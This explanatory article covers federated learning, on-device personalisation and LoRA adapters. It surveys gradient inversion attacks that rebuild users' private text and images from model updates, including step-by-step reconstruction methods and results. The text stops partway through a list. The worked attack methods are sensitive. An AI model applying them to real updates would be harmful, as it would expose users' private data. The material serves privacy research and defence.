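# Federated learning for personalised models: its known failures and whether they apply to AI that adapts to individual users

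## How federated learning trains and personalises a model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold separately, without gathering the data in one place. Google researchers introduced the method and its name in 2016, primarily for use on mobile phones. Its best-known use is still Gboard, Google's keyboard app, whose word suggestions come from models that users' phones help to train. Developers often follow this training with personalisation, which fits the model to each user.

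People write differently in chat messages than in Wikipedia articles, so a keyboard model does best if it can learn from real messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues made this point in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), the paper that named federated learning. Nobody has to label the messages, because the next word a person types is the word the model should have predicted. But people also type passwords and private conversations, which is a good reason not to copy everything they type to a company's servers.

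### Parameters, gradients and training steps

A machine-learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means changing them until the formula gives good answers.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. If w is 3 and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 10, the model predicts 6, which is off by 4. Training usually uses a penalty such as the squared error, which here is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the squared error changes as w increases. Here it is −16, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. A training step moves w a little in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, w increases by 0.01 × 16, from 3 to 3.16. The output rises to 6.32, and the squared error drops to about 13.5. After many such steps on many examples, w settles near the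 value that fits them best overall.

Real models use the same arithmetic on more numbers. The largest word-prediction model in the 2016 experiments had 4,950,544 parameters, and its gradient was a list with one number for each. Each number shows how its parameter should change to reduce the error on the current examples, so different examples give a different list.

### One round of federated averaging

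In ordinary training, the operator has all the examples and updates the model one step at a time. Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, divides the work between a server and a set of clients. A client is a device or institution that holds its own data and takes part in training.

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical training round. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. The server sends each chosen client the current shared model and a training program, which the client runs on its own data. The client then sends back an update, which is either a gradient or the change local training made to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model,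 and starts again with a new selection of clients.

The average is a weighted one. If client k has n_k examples and all the clients in the round have n between them, the server multiplies that client's update by n_k/n before adding it in. Here is one round for a single parameter and three clients:

| Examples | Weight | Update | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
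| 60 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | | −0.2 |

If the parameter was 2.0 before the round, it is now 1.8. The server would get the same value by taking the clients' finished models, in which the parameter is 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and averaging them with the same weights.

A plain average of the three updates would have been about +0.17, so the weighting reverses the direction of the change. The client with 10 examples computed a change of +1 but receives a model in which the parameter has decreased. This is intended, because the algorithm is designed to minimise error over all examples, which gives clients with more examples more weight.

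If every client takes one step on all of its data, this procedure is the same as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data of the clients in that round. Federated averaging lets each client take many steps before it reports, so the result no longer matches pooled training exactly, but training needs far less communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed phones that upload at 1 MB per second or less and join only a few rounds a day, so the number of rounds limited training much more than local computation did. They tested federated averaging on 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated clients. The model needed 820 rounds to predict the next word correctly 10.5% of the time when clients took one step per round, but only 35 with federated averaging.

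Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks generally doesn't work, but it can when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition by sending every client the same model at the start of each round. Too much local training can still spoil the result, as happened when a model trained on Shakespeare's lines stopped improving or diverged after very large numbers of passes over the local data.

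According to Avent and colleagues, a typical training round on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The versions sent to phones during training are temporary. Engineers evaluate a new model and try it on a fraction of devices before releasing it to users in stages.

### Phones, institutions and the main deployments

Avent and colleagues call training across phones "cross-device" and training across institutions "cross-silo". A cross-device system may have up to ten billion clients, most of them unreachable at a given moment, and at least 5% of those that start a round can be expected to drop out. The server does not address phones individually, and a phone will probably help train a given model only once. A cross-silo system has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always online and can join every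 round. Algorithms that need clients to keep information from one round to the next therefore suit hospitals much better than phones. Current cross-silo projects include training on several hospitals' medical records and detecting fraud across banks (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

Google had a proof of concept for federated learning in its Gboard keyboard in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues reported that Google's system was ready for problems spanning tens of millions of phones, with federated averaging as the main algorithm. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection on Android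 and suggested replies in its Messages app.

Meta's system, described in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), changes the shared model as soon as a set number of updates has arrived, instead of training in fixed rounds. The server weights each update by its number of examples and by how out of date the phone's starting model was. In training a next-word model across nearly 100 million devices, this was about five times faster than waiting for whole groups of phones to finish.

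Apple built its federated system to test and tune features that adapt on the device, starting with speech recognition, and only later extended it to train shared neural networks, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021). By 2019 Apple was using federated learning for its QuickType keyboard and for the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri".

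*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Apple project, which trained the model that picks an app when a user asks the assistant to, say, play music. In a simulation of training from scratch on about 788,000 examples, federated training with noise added for privacy reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for ordinary central training on the same data. On real devices, the federated model raised the share of requests that went straight to the right app from 89.18% to 89.86%. In a two-week trial on about 15 million devices, the assistant stopped to ask which app the user meant 15.6% less often. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to newer data, since the old model had learned from older server records and people's habits had changed. Federated training helped by giving the model access to recent data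 that was still on the phones, rather than by fitting the model better.

### Three definitions of federated learning

Under the 2016 definition, each client's training data is "never uploaded to the server", and the client sends only a model update. Avent and colleagues broadened the definition in 2019 to cover organisations as well as phones, but still required raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". They added that updates should contain the minimum information the task needs and be aggregated as early as possible.

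*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that data stay on the device. Under its definition, clients must keep "full control over their data", over which computations may use it, and over how those computations anonymise their results.

Daly and colleagues at Google changed the definition in 2024 for practical reasons. Phones can only train models of up to roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Outsiders also had no good way to check what the server did with the updates. In Google's newer system for Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data, and hardware-isolated areas of Google's servers, known as enclaves, carry out the training. This system fits the 2024 definition but neither of the earlier ones.

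It is fair to complain that Google loosened the definition to suit itself, since the 2024 paper offers the looser definition together with the server-side design that needs it. Daly and colleagues rightly reply that the label was never enough to establish how private a system is, and that a company has to explain how its system handles each aspect of privacy. But under the older definitions, "federated" meant that users' raw data stayed where it was, and the word no longer guarantees that.

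### Shared models, personal models and memory stores

A product that "learns from its user" may be doing any of three things, and they carry different risks.

| | What changes | What leaves the device | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model, federated training | The parameters of one common model | An update or, under the 2024 definition, encrypted data | All users |
| Personal model, training on the device | Parameters that serve one user | Nothing | That user |
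| Memory store | Saved text or records, with no change to parameters | Nothing if the assistant runs on the device; otherwise the saved text | That user |

Gboard's federated learning belongs in the first row. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* tells users that their phone sends what it has learned from the text they type, but not the text itself, and that Google combines this with what other phones have learned.

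The second row needs no federation at all. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces, an Apple representative said that as the keyboard learns about its user, the device trains itself for that user "without the information leaving the device". No other user gains anything from this, and no server receives an update that someone could analyse. (A personal model can also sit on a company's server, in which case the data has to go there too.)

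An assistant with a memory store writes down facts, such as the user being vegetarian, and reads them back in later conversations. The model's parameters don't change. Anyone with access to the notes can read the facts directly instead of having to infer them from a list of numbers.

Companies mix these arrangements, and their wording can make them even harder to tell apart. Google lists an option named "Personalize for you" among Gboard's federated learning settings. Its 2017 announcement of federated learning, quoted in Clark's *Federated Learning* (2017), promised that "the improved model on your phone can also be used immediately" for a personal experience, but Avent and colleagues wrote two years later that the models in training make no live predictions for users. Apple's speech recogniser is a true hybrid. Each device builds its own language model from local data, and the server uses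 accuracy scores from the devices to tune a few settings of the procedure that builds it. The user's words and the personal model both stay on the device.

Usually, many clients train a shared model together, and then each continues training its own copy on its own data.

### Adapters and low-rank updates

Storing a separate copy of the model for each user is practical for a keyboard predictor but impractical for a large language model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 GB. Developers instead freeze the large model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the large model's behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

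Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W. Full retraining could change every entry of W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a correction, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. Training changes only B, a tall, narrow matrix, and A, a short, wide one. The matrices' shared inner dimension is the rank, r.

Suppose W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 8. Then B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000. Each holds 8,000 numbers, so the adapter has 16,000 parameters for this matrix instead of 1,000,000. The product BA is still 1,000 by 1,000, but it is restricted because every row is a mixture of the same eight rows of A.

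In general, a rank-r update has r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, while the full matrix has inputs × outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). The reduction is therefore greater for larger matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, a rank-8 update has 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task requires only restricted changes of this sort, and their results support this. On four families of language models, LoRA matched or beat full retraining, and for GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. They set B to zero at the start, so the adapter has no effect on the model until it is trained.

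The GPT-3 adapter was 35 MB at rank 4, applied to two of the matrices in each attention layer. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 GB because they share one base model, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35,000 GB. An operator can keep the base model loaded and swap adapters in and out, which makes an adapter per user conceivable.

LoRA helps less with training on phones than these figures suggest. A phone has less to train and send, but it must still run the whole frozen model to compute the adapter's updates. Daly and colleagues expected adapters to let phones train larger models together, but still thought models with billions of parameters were out of reach.

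An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* toolkit let developers train adapters that gave the iPhone's built-in language model skills for a particular app. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, one developer noted that every change of the base model meant retraining the adapters, and Apple answered that it was ending support for them with version 27 of its operating systems. Apple's own adapters are for features, not individual users. In the 2026 generation of its foundation models, it uses them for particular photo-editing tools, and it states that it does not train these models on users' private data or interactions. If each user had an adapter, every change of the base model would mean retraining all of them.

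Federated learning and the personalisation that follows it have three known failures, which may also affect AI assistants that learn from their users. A client's update can reveal the private data used to compute it. Users' data can differ so much that one shared model works badly for some of them. A personal model can also drift, either by failing to keep up with changes in the user's habits or by losing general skills and safety training as it adapts.

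## How a model update can reveal the data behind it

In federated learning, the server operator knows the shared model and the training program that each client received. A client's data is the only input to its update that the operator doesn't know. Gradient inversion means working backwards from the update to reconstruct that data.

In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training examples from an update, without needing a suspected record or a finished model. This differs from membership inference, where the attacker already has a record, such as one patient's file, and wants to find out whether it was in the training data. It also differs from memorisation, where a trained model retains details of particular training examples, which people who use the finished model may be able to extract. If the operator deleted every update after use, nobody could invert those updates later,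 but the finished model would still contain whatever it had memorised.

### Passive and tampering servers

Most research on gradient inversion treats the server as the attacker, and the results depend heavily on what the server is allowed to do. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) considers a server that runs the training correctly but studies the updates it receives. The server may store and analyse each client's update separately, but it may not redesign the model to make the attack easier or send clients parameters that differ from those of the real shared model. Such a server is usually called "honest-but-curious", though "passive" is simpler.

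A server is usually called "malicious" if it sends clients a model altered to make their training produce more revealing updates. This tampering makes much stronger attacks possible, but unlike a passive attack, it leaves evidence that a client could in principle find by inspecting the model it received.

### The leak in a single layer

The simplest leak needs only division. Much of a neural network consists of linear layers, and each unit in such a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then adds one more parameter, the bias. With two inputs, the unit's output is

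z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let e be the rate at which the model's overall error changes as z increases. If w₁ increases slightly, z increases by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is e × x₁. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is e × x₂. If b increases, z increases by the same amount, so the gradient for b is e. The client's update contains all three gradients, and dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x₁ and x₂.

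Suppose the input is (2, −1) and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is then (1, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, −1), which is the client's data. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights or the correct answer for this example.

Geiping and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the input to any fully connected layer this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like, as long as the error is nonzero for at least one of the layer's units. In the first layer this input is the original data, but deeper in the network it is an intermediate result from which the attacker still has to work out the photo or sentence.

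Clients usually compute a gradient on a batch of several examples, and this spoils the division. Here is the same unit with a second example:

| | Input | Error | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | (2, −1) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (2, −1) |
| Second example | (0, 3) | −0.25 | (0, −0.75) | −0.25 | (0, 3) |
| Sum | | | (1, −1.25) | 0.25 | (4, −5) |

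The server sees only the last row, and (4, −5) matches neither input. It is twice the first input minus the second. The multipliers 2 and −1 are each example's error divided by the total error, 0.5/0.25 and −0.25/0.25. The attacker doesn't know the separate errors, so it has no direct way to separate the two inputs. Sending the average instead of the sum would make no difference, because the division cancels the averaging factor.

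Batches do not always give this protection. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many networks use units that switch off when z is negative, and an example adds nothing to the gradient of a unit it leaves switched off. If only one example in the batch switches a unit on, the ratio for that unit exactly equals that example.

Even then, the attacker may not know which ratios are real examples. A person can usually see that something is wrong with a mixture of two photos, but in a table of numbers, (4, −5) looks as plausible as (2, −1).

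### Guessing the data and comparing gradients

When division fails, the attacker can search for data that would have produced the update. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, proposed this method at a time when, they wrote, people had long believed that gradients were safe to share. It has four steps:

1. Make up an input x′ and a label y′ from random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient that x′ and y′ would produce on the shared model.
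3. Measure its distance from the gradient the client sent.
4. Change x′ and y′ slightly to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

If g is the client's gradient and g(x′, y′) is the gradient of the guess, the attacker minimises

‖g(x′, y′) − g‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all parameters. This is training in reverse, since the parameters stay fixed while the data changes.

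Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly perfect copies of small images, including handwritten digits and faces. They also tried three sentences from a conference website with the language model BERT. After 30 steps, a string of random word fragments had become an almost exact copy of the conference's call for papers. But the conditions were easy, because the networks had random parameters, as they would before training, and the researchers had altered the image network to make its gradients smoother. They reported that larger batches took more steps to recover.

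*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) improved the method by showing that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient instead of guessing it. In an ordinary classifier, the bias gradient for each class in the last layer is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the only negative number identifies the second class as the label.

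Geiping and colleagues tackled trained networks. A trained network makes small errors, so its gradients are small too, but their direction still carries information about the data. They therefore compared only the directions of the two gradients, minimising

1 − cos(g(x′, y′), g) + α·TV(x′)

The first two terms sum to zero when the gradients point the same way. TV, or total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours natural-looking images, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

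The newer method produced recognisable photographs from ResNet-152, a deep, trained image network. On a smaller trained network, its reconstructions averaged 13.95 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, compared with 6.90 for the 2019 method. The 2019 method did far better on the small untrained network from its own experiments, scoring 46.25 against 18.00. Its original success was therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on networks in real use.

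Results also varied from image to image. The attack reconstructed a photo of two fish clearly but recovered almost nothing of a black swan photo. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 images, Geiping and colleagues could still recognise several of them, so a poor average reconstruction does not mean that every image is protected.

### Why text can come back exactly

Searching by small changes suits images because pixel values can be adjusted gradually. Text looked like a harder target because it consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. However, a language model has a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker with a reliable test for a single token can try every token instead.

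*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the first attention layer passes the embeddings through linear units. As in the two-example table, each unit's weight gradient is a mixture of its inputs. The errors differ between units, so the attacker gets many different mixtures of the same embeddings.

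Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In both, the third number is the sum of the first two. The same is true of any weighted sum of the two embeddings, so all these sums lie on one plane. The attacker doesn't know the tokens, but can find the plane from the gradients and then check which embeddings in the vocabulary lie on it. The embedding (1, 0, 1) passes, but (1, 1, 0) fails because its third number would have to be 2. A random embedding has almost no chance of lying exactly on the plane.

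If each embedding had only two numbers, mixtures of the two tokens would fill the whole space and every candidate would pass. In general, the check works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than each embedding has numbers (the model's width). The set of all possible mixtures is called the span, so this is a span check.

The first check gives the attacker a set of tokens, and the second check puts them in order. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the second attention layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can therefore build each sentence one token at a time from the beginning, keeping only the versions that pass a span check on the second layer's gradient. In one GPT-2 test with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first check reduced the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second check identified exactly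 the 32 correct ones.

Petrov and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-1, which compares the words in the reconstruction with those in the original, and ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words. A high ROUGE-2 score means the words are also in the right order. With GPT-2 and batches of eight short sentences, an earlier search-based attack scored 8.9 on ROUGE-1, and DAGER scored 100. The table gives DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores on sentences from film reviews.

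| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | Llama 2 7B (width 4,096) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

These sentences average about 21 words, so 64 of them contain more than 1,300 tokens. That is too many for GPT-2's 768 dimensions but well within Llama's 4,096. Larger models therefore expose more text, even though their calculations are longer and more complicated.

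Several local training steps did not stop the attack either. When clients made ten passes over 16 sentences before sending an update, the attack still scored 95.4. The embeddings that enter the first attention layer do not depend on that layer's parameters, so they stay the same when those parameters change.

DAGER is much weaker against models such as BERT, in which every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can't build a sentence one token at a time and has to search through combinations. On batches of eight film-review sentences, the score fell to 37.1.

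*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail check with a search that moves a guessed embedding closer to the span. On a BERT-style model, it recovered about 60% of the words in batches of up to 16 sequences. On such models it was also faster than earlier attacks. It tolerates small amounts of added noise that defeat DAGER but, unlike DAGER, requires the attacker to know the length of each text. On a GPT-style model, the attacker must also repeat the search for every token, by default with 500 random starts of 3,000 steps each.

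### What changes when clients train only an adapter

All the text attacks so far use gradients from the full model. A client that trains only an adapter sends far fewer numbers, but this may not protect its data.

With LoRA, the server sees gradients only for the small matrices A and B. If the rank is r, A has r rows, and the gradient of each row is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The attacker therefore gets at most r different weighted sums from A, however wide the model is.

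If the batch has no more tokens than the rank r, the r mixtures reveal the tokens' whole span, and the check works as before. With more tokens, the mixtures cover only part of the span, so the correct tokens generally fail the check along with the wrong ones. For example, two mixtures of three tokens define a plane in a three-dimensional space, and generally none of the three tokens lies on that plane.

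Petrov and colleagues got scores of about 95 against LoRA, but they used a rank of 256 and batches of four sentences, and they had to train the adapter for three passes over the dataset first. LoRA starts with B at zero, so the gradient of A is also zero and the first update reveals nothing through A. Typical ranks are between 1 and 64. At rank 8, a passive server using this method on one layer could handle only eight tokens, fewer than most sentences contain.

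#### A passive server and bottleneck adapters

A bottleneck adapter, unlike LoRA, is a small block between the layers of the frozen model that shortens each token's list of numbers, applies a simple function and expands the list again. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these adapters, called UTR, in which the server is passive. The attack requires one adapter directly after the embedding layer and others between later layers. Chen and colleagues mention LoRA as an example of an adapter, but they say the attack would not directly apply to other designs, which include LoRA.

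Units in a bottleneck adapter have biases, so in the first stage the attacker can divide each unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the single-layer example, to get a mixture of token embeddings. Because the embedding layer is frozen, the attacker knows the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and can check each one against the span of the mixtures. This gives an unordered list of words. In the second stage, the attacker combines these words into sentences, discards those that are ungrammatical or make little sense, and checks the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

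Chen and colleagues report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores above 99 for batches of up to 128 sentences. By their formula, these scores are the percentages of the original words and word pairs that appear in the reconstruction. A score of 100 therefore means that the attacker recovered essentially all the text, though the reconstruction could also include sentences that the client never had. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the scores were 100 on all three datasets for batches of 128. With GPT-2 Large, they were 100 on the dataset with the shortest sentences but zero on the other two for batches of 64 and 128.

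The width of the bottleneck limits how many different tokens the attacker can recover. In the main experiments, the bottleneck was half as wide as the model, or 640 for GPT-2 Large, and narrower adapters leaked less. This limit may explain the zeros, since 64 film-review sentences have about 1,300 words, though fewer different tokens because some words repeat. The experiments also used only the first two layers of each language model, partly because the researchers had a single consumer graphics card.

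UTR's reported lead over DAGER is less informative, because DAGER needs gradients from attention layers, which are frozen here, so it was bound to do badly. Chen and colleagues also wrote their own version of DAGER, saying its code was not public, although the DAGER paper links to it. UTR's results against Qwen are still strong evidence that freezing the base model and training only a small part does not by itself keep text private.

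#### A tampering server and LoRA

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around LoRA's rank limit by assuming a malicious server. The server alters both the base model and the adapter values it sends to clients, so that each part of the adapter's gradient consists almost entirely of one token from one position in the text. LoRA adapters usually sit in many layers, so the attacker can use different layers for different positions and recover more tokens than the rank of any single adapter.

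Sami and colleagues tested this on 16-token texts from five datasets, using LoRA adapters of rank 4. With three of the four models, the reconstructions were perfect or nearly so. With the fourth, BERT-large, they scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction. The attack worked as well with a rank of 2 spread over several layers as with a rank of 16 in one layer, so choosing a lower rank is not a reliable defence against this server.

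Larger batches gave the client more protection. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. It also worked on small photographs, which have no vocabulary to search.

The doctored model is useless for its official task, and Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve its accuracy. They argue that users would probably not notice, because phones train in the background and the attack takes only one round. This is plausible for phones, but a hospital whose staff check each model before training on patient records would be more likely to notice the attack.

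Tampering can also let the attacker tell real records from mixtures. Diana and colleagues had the server choose parameters that separate the records in a batch, then used a mathematical test to check whether a given region contains only one record. If so, the attacker recovers that record and knows it is correct. They recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data, but only for clients that take a single training step on all their data before sending an update.

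### When the attacker is another client

Each of these attacks assumes that the server can see one client's update separately. Other clients normally see only the shared model before and after a round. They can calculate the average update from the difference and subtract their own contribution. The remainder mixes together everyone else's text, in which the number of tokens usually far exceeds the model's width, so DAGER's check fails.

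*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a passive client can still recover other clients' exact sentences from a mixture of their gradients. The gradient of the embedding layer reveals which tokens the other clients used, and the attacker uses a language model to arrange them into likely sentences. The attacker then computes the gradient each candidate sentence would have produced and checks whether the mixture contains it in consistent proportions. When a sentence passes, the attacker subtracts its gradient from the mixture and searches again.

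The earlier table shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose the attacker has worked out that one of the two inputs was (2, −1), with an error of 0.5. Subtracting its gradients, (1, −0.5) and 0.5, from the sums leaves (0, −0.75) and −0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives the other input, (0, 3).

The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word when the mixture contained up to four times as many tokens as the model's width. Every sentence the attacker accepted was real. For a model of width 4,096, four times the width is about 16,000 tokens across all the other clients. A few institutions that each computed a gradient on a small batch could stay below that, but a round with thousands of phones would usually far exceed it.

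Shrikanth and colleagues assumed that each client trains the full model rather than an adapter and sends the gradient from a single step. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) had already argued that many attack results depend on simplified models or idealised training conditions. A larger systematic study from the same year also found the attacks limited.

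## Whether these attacks succeed under realistic training

Attacks in the laboratory show that an update can reveal private data. For the operator of a real federated system to steal data this way, five conditions have to hold:

1. The operator can see one client's update separately.
2. The update comes from few examples and few training steps.
3. The model is in a state in which its gradients reveal data.
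4. The client sends the update unaltered.
5. The recovered data is sensitive.

Du, Hu and colleagues tested most of these conditions on images in *SoK* (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, and concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Attacks on text contradict part of that conclusion.

### What the attacker sees and knows

In plain federated averaging, the operator can study each client's update before averaging them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates, takes this access away. Du and colleagues assumed that the operator has it and asked what else the published attacks need. They sorted the attackers' assumptions into six levels:

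| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The update, the model, the number of examples and the size of each | Easy to get |
| 1 | General knowledge, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar | Easy to get |
| 2 | Knowledge of the kind of data the client holds, which helps in training an image generator | Strong assumption |
| 3 | The client's training settings, such as its batch size and number of passes | Strong assumption |
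| 4 | Batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages and variances computed inside the network on the client's data | Strong assumption |
| 5 | The ability to tamper with the model or the training procedure | Unrealistic, because clients could easily notice |

The level 3 rating is questionable, since the operator normally supplies the training program and so knows its settings. But this makes little difference to the study's results, because knowing the batch size barely helped the attacker.

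### Photos after several training steps

Many attacks assume that the client puts all its data in one batch and takes a single step. Du and colleagues tried longer training on small photos from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Identical images score 0, and Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Here the client trains repeatedly on the same batch:

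| Attack | Images | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct search | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| Search with an image generator | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| Direct search | 8 from CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| Search with an image generator | 8 from CIFAR-100 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

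By the fourth step, every attack had failed. The attacker sees only the total change to the model and tries to match it as if it were one gradient, but each step after the first starts from a slightly different model. Du and colleagues show that the resulting error builds up over successive steps.

When the client worked through its photos in small batches, the attacks failed after three to six batches. Du and colleagues add that real clients would take many more steps, because they typically hold thousands of examples. That is plausible for a hospital but doubtful for a phone. The social-network data in the 2016 experiments, for example, had about 20 posts per author.

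Larger batches also made the attacks less successful. With a single training step, the attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. Direct search recovered 67% of the images in batches of 5, 4% in batches of 20 and none in batches of 50. But averages can understate the risk to individual images. In batches of 20, the attacker still had a 47.5% chance of recovering the most exposed image. With an image generator and batches of 100, the average score of 0.132 looked safe, but the attacker had an 8.75% chance of recovering the most exposed image.

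Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that passive attacks by direct search need the fewest assumptions but perform poorly, and that taking several local training steps helps resist them. They also derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size. This is only weak evidence that larger batches hinder reconstruction, because the actual error need not rise with the bound. The proof also assumes that the attacker's search has a single lowest point, which is generally untrue for deep networks.

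*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same with medical images. The study simulated nine clients that trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight clients held between 8 and 512 images each and trained in batches of 4 or 8. The ninth held a single image, so its update came from one example and one step. The attack began with an average of public X-rays and adjusted it to match a client's update. The result was reliably closer to a real patient's X-ray than the starting average only for the ninth client. Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk.

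Some image results don't fit this pattern. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports recovering image data with an attack designed for clients that make several passes over several batches. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on clients that train LoRA adapters on 16 small photos for two to eight steps. One attack improved as the number of steps rose, and another got only slightly worse. Higher resolution may still protect images. Guo and colleagues recovered low-resolution images from clients that trained only a small part of the model, but failed with high-resolution ones.

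### Text after several training steps

Du and colleagues ran no experiments on text but argued that the attacks pose only a limited threat to language models. Several later results suggest otherwise. *SOMP* (2026) reports an attack on clients training GPT-2 on film-review sentences in batches of four. After two passes over the data, the attack scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures matching words. After 20 passes, it still scored 95.7, and 94.4 for matching word pairs. DAGER, the span-check attack, had remained similarly effective after ten passes.

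The single-layer example helps explain why extra steps offer so little protection here. Suppose a client takes two steps on the input (2, −1), with errors of 0.5 and then 0.4. The weight gradients are (1, −0.5) and (0.8, −0.4), which add up to (1.8, −0.9). The bias gradients add up to 0.9. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (2, −1) again, because the second step changed the error but not the input.

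With several inputs, the total is still a mixture of those inputs, so a span check can work even after many steps, as long as the client has fewer tokens than the model's width. An attacker who searches for a photo has to reproduce the whole update, and every extra step makes that harder. This difference in method explains much of the apparent disagreement between the image and text studies.

They do disagree about large language models. Du and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that attacks would work on them:

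- **Batch size.** Training GPT-3 used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, far more than any attack can handle. But that was central training in a data centre, and one person's phone holds much less text.
- **Partial updates.** Clients often train only an adapter, which gives the attacker less to work with. Chen and colleagues and Sami and colleagues have since recovered text from adapter updates, though Sami and colleagues needed a tampering server.
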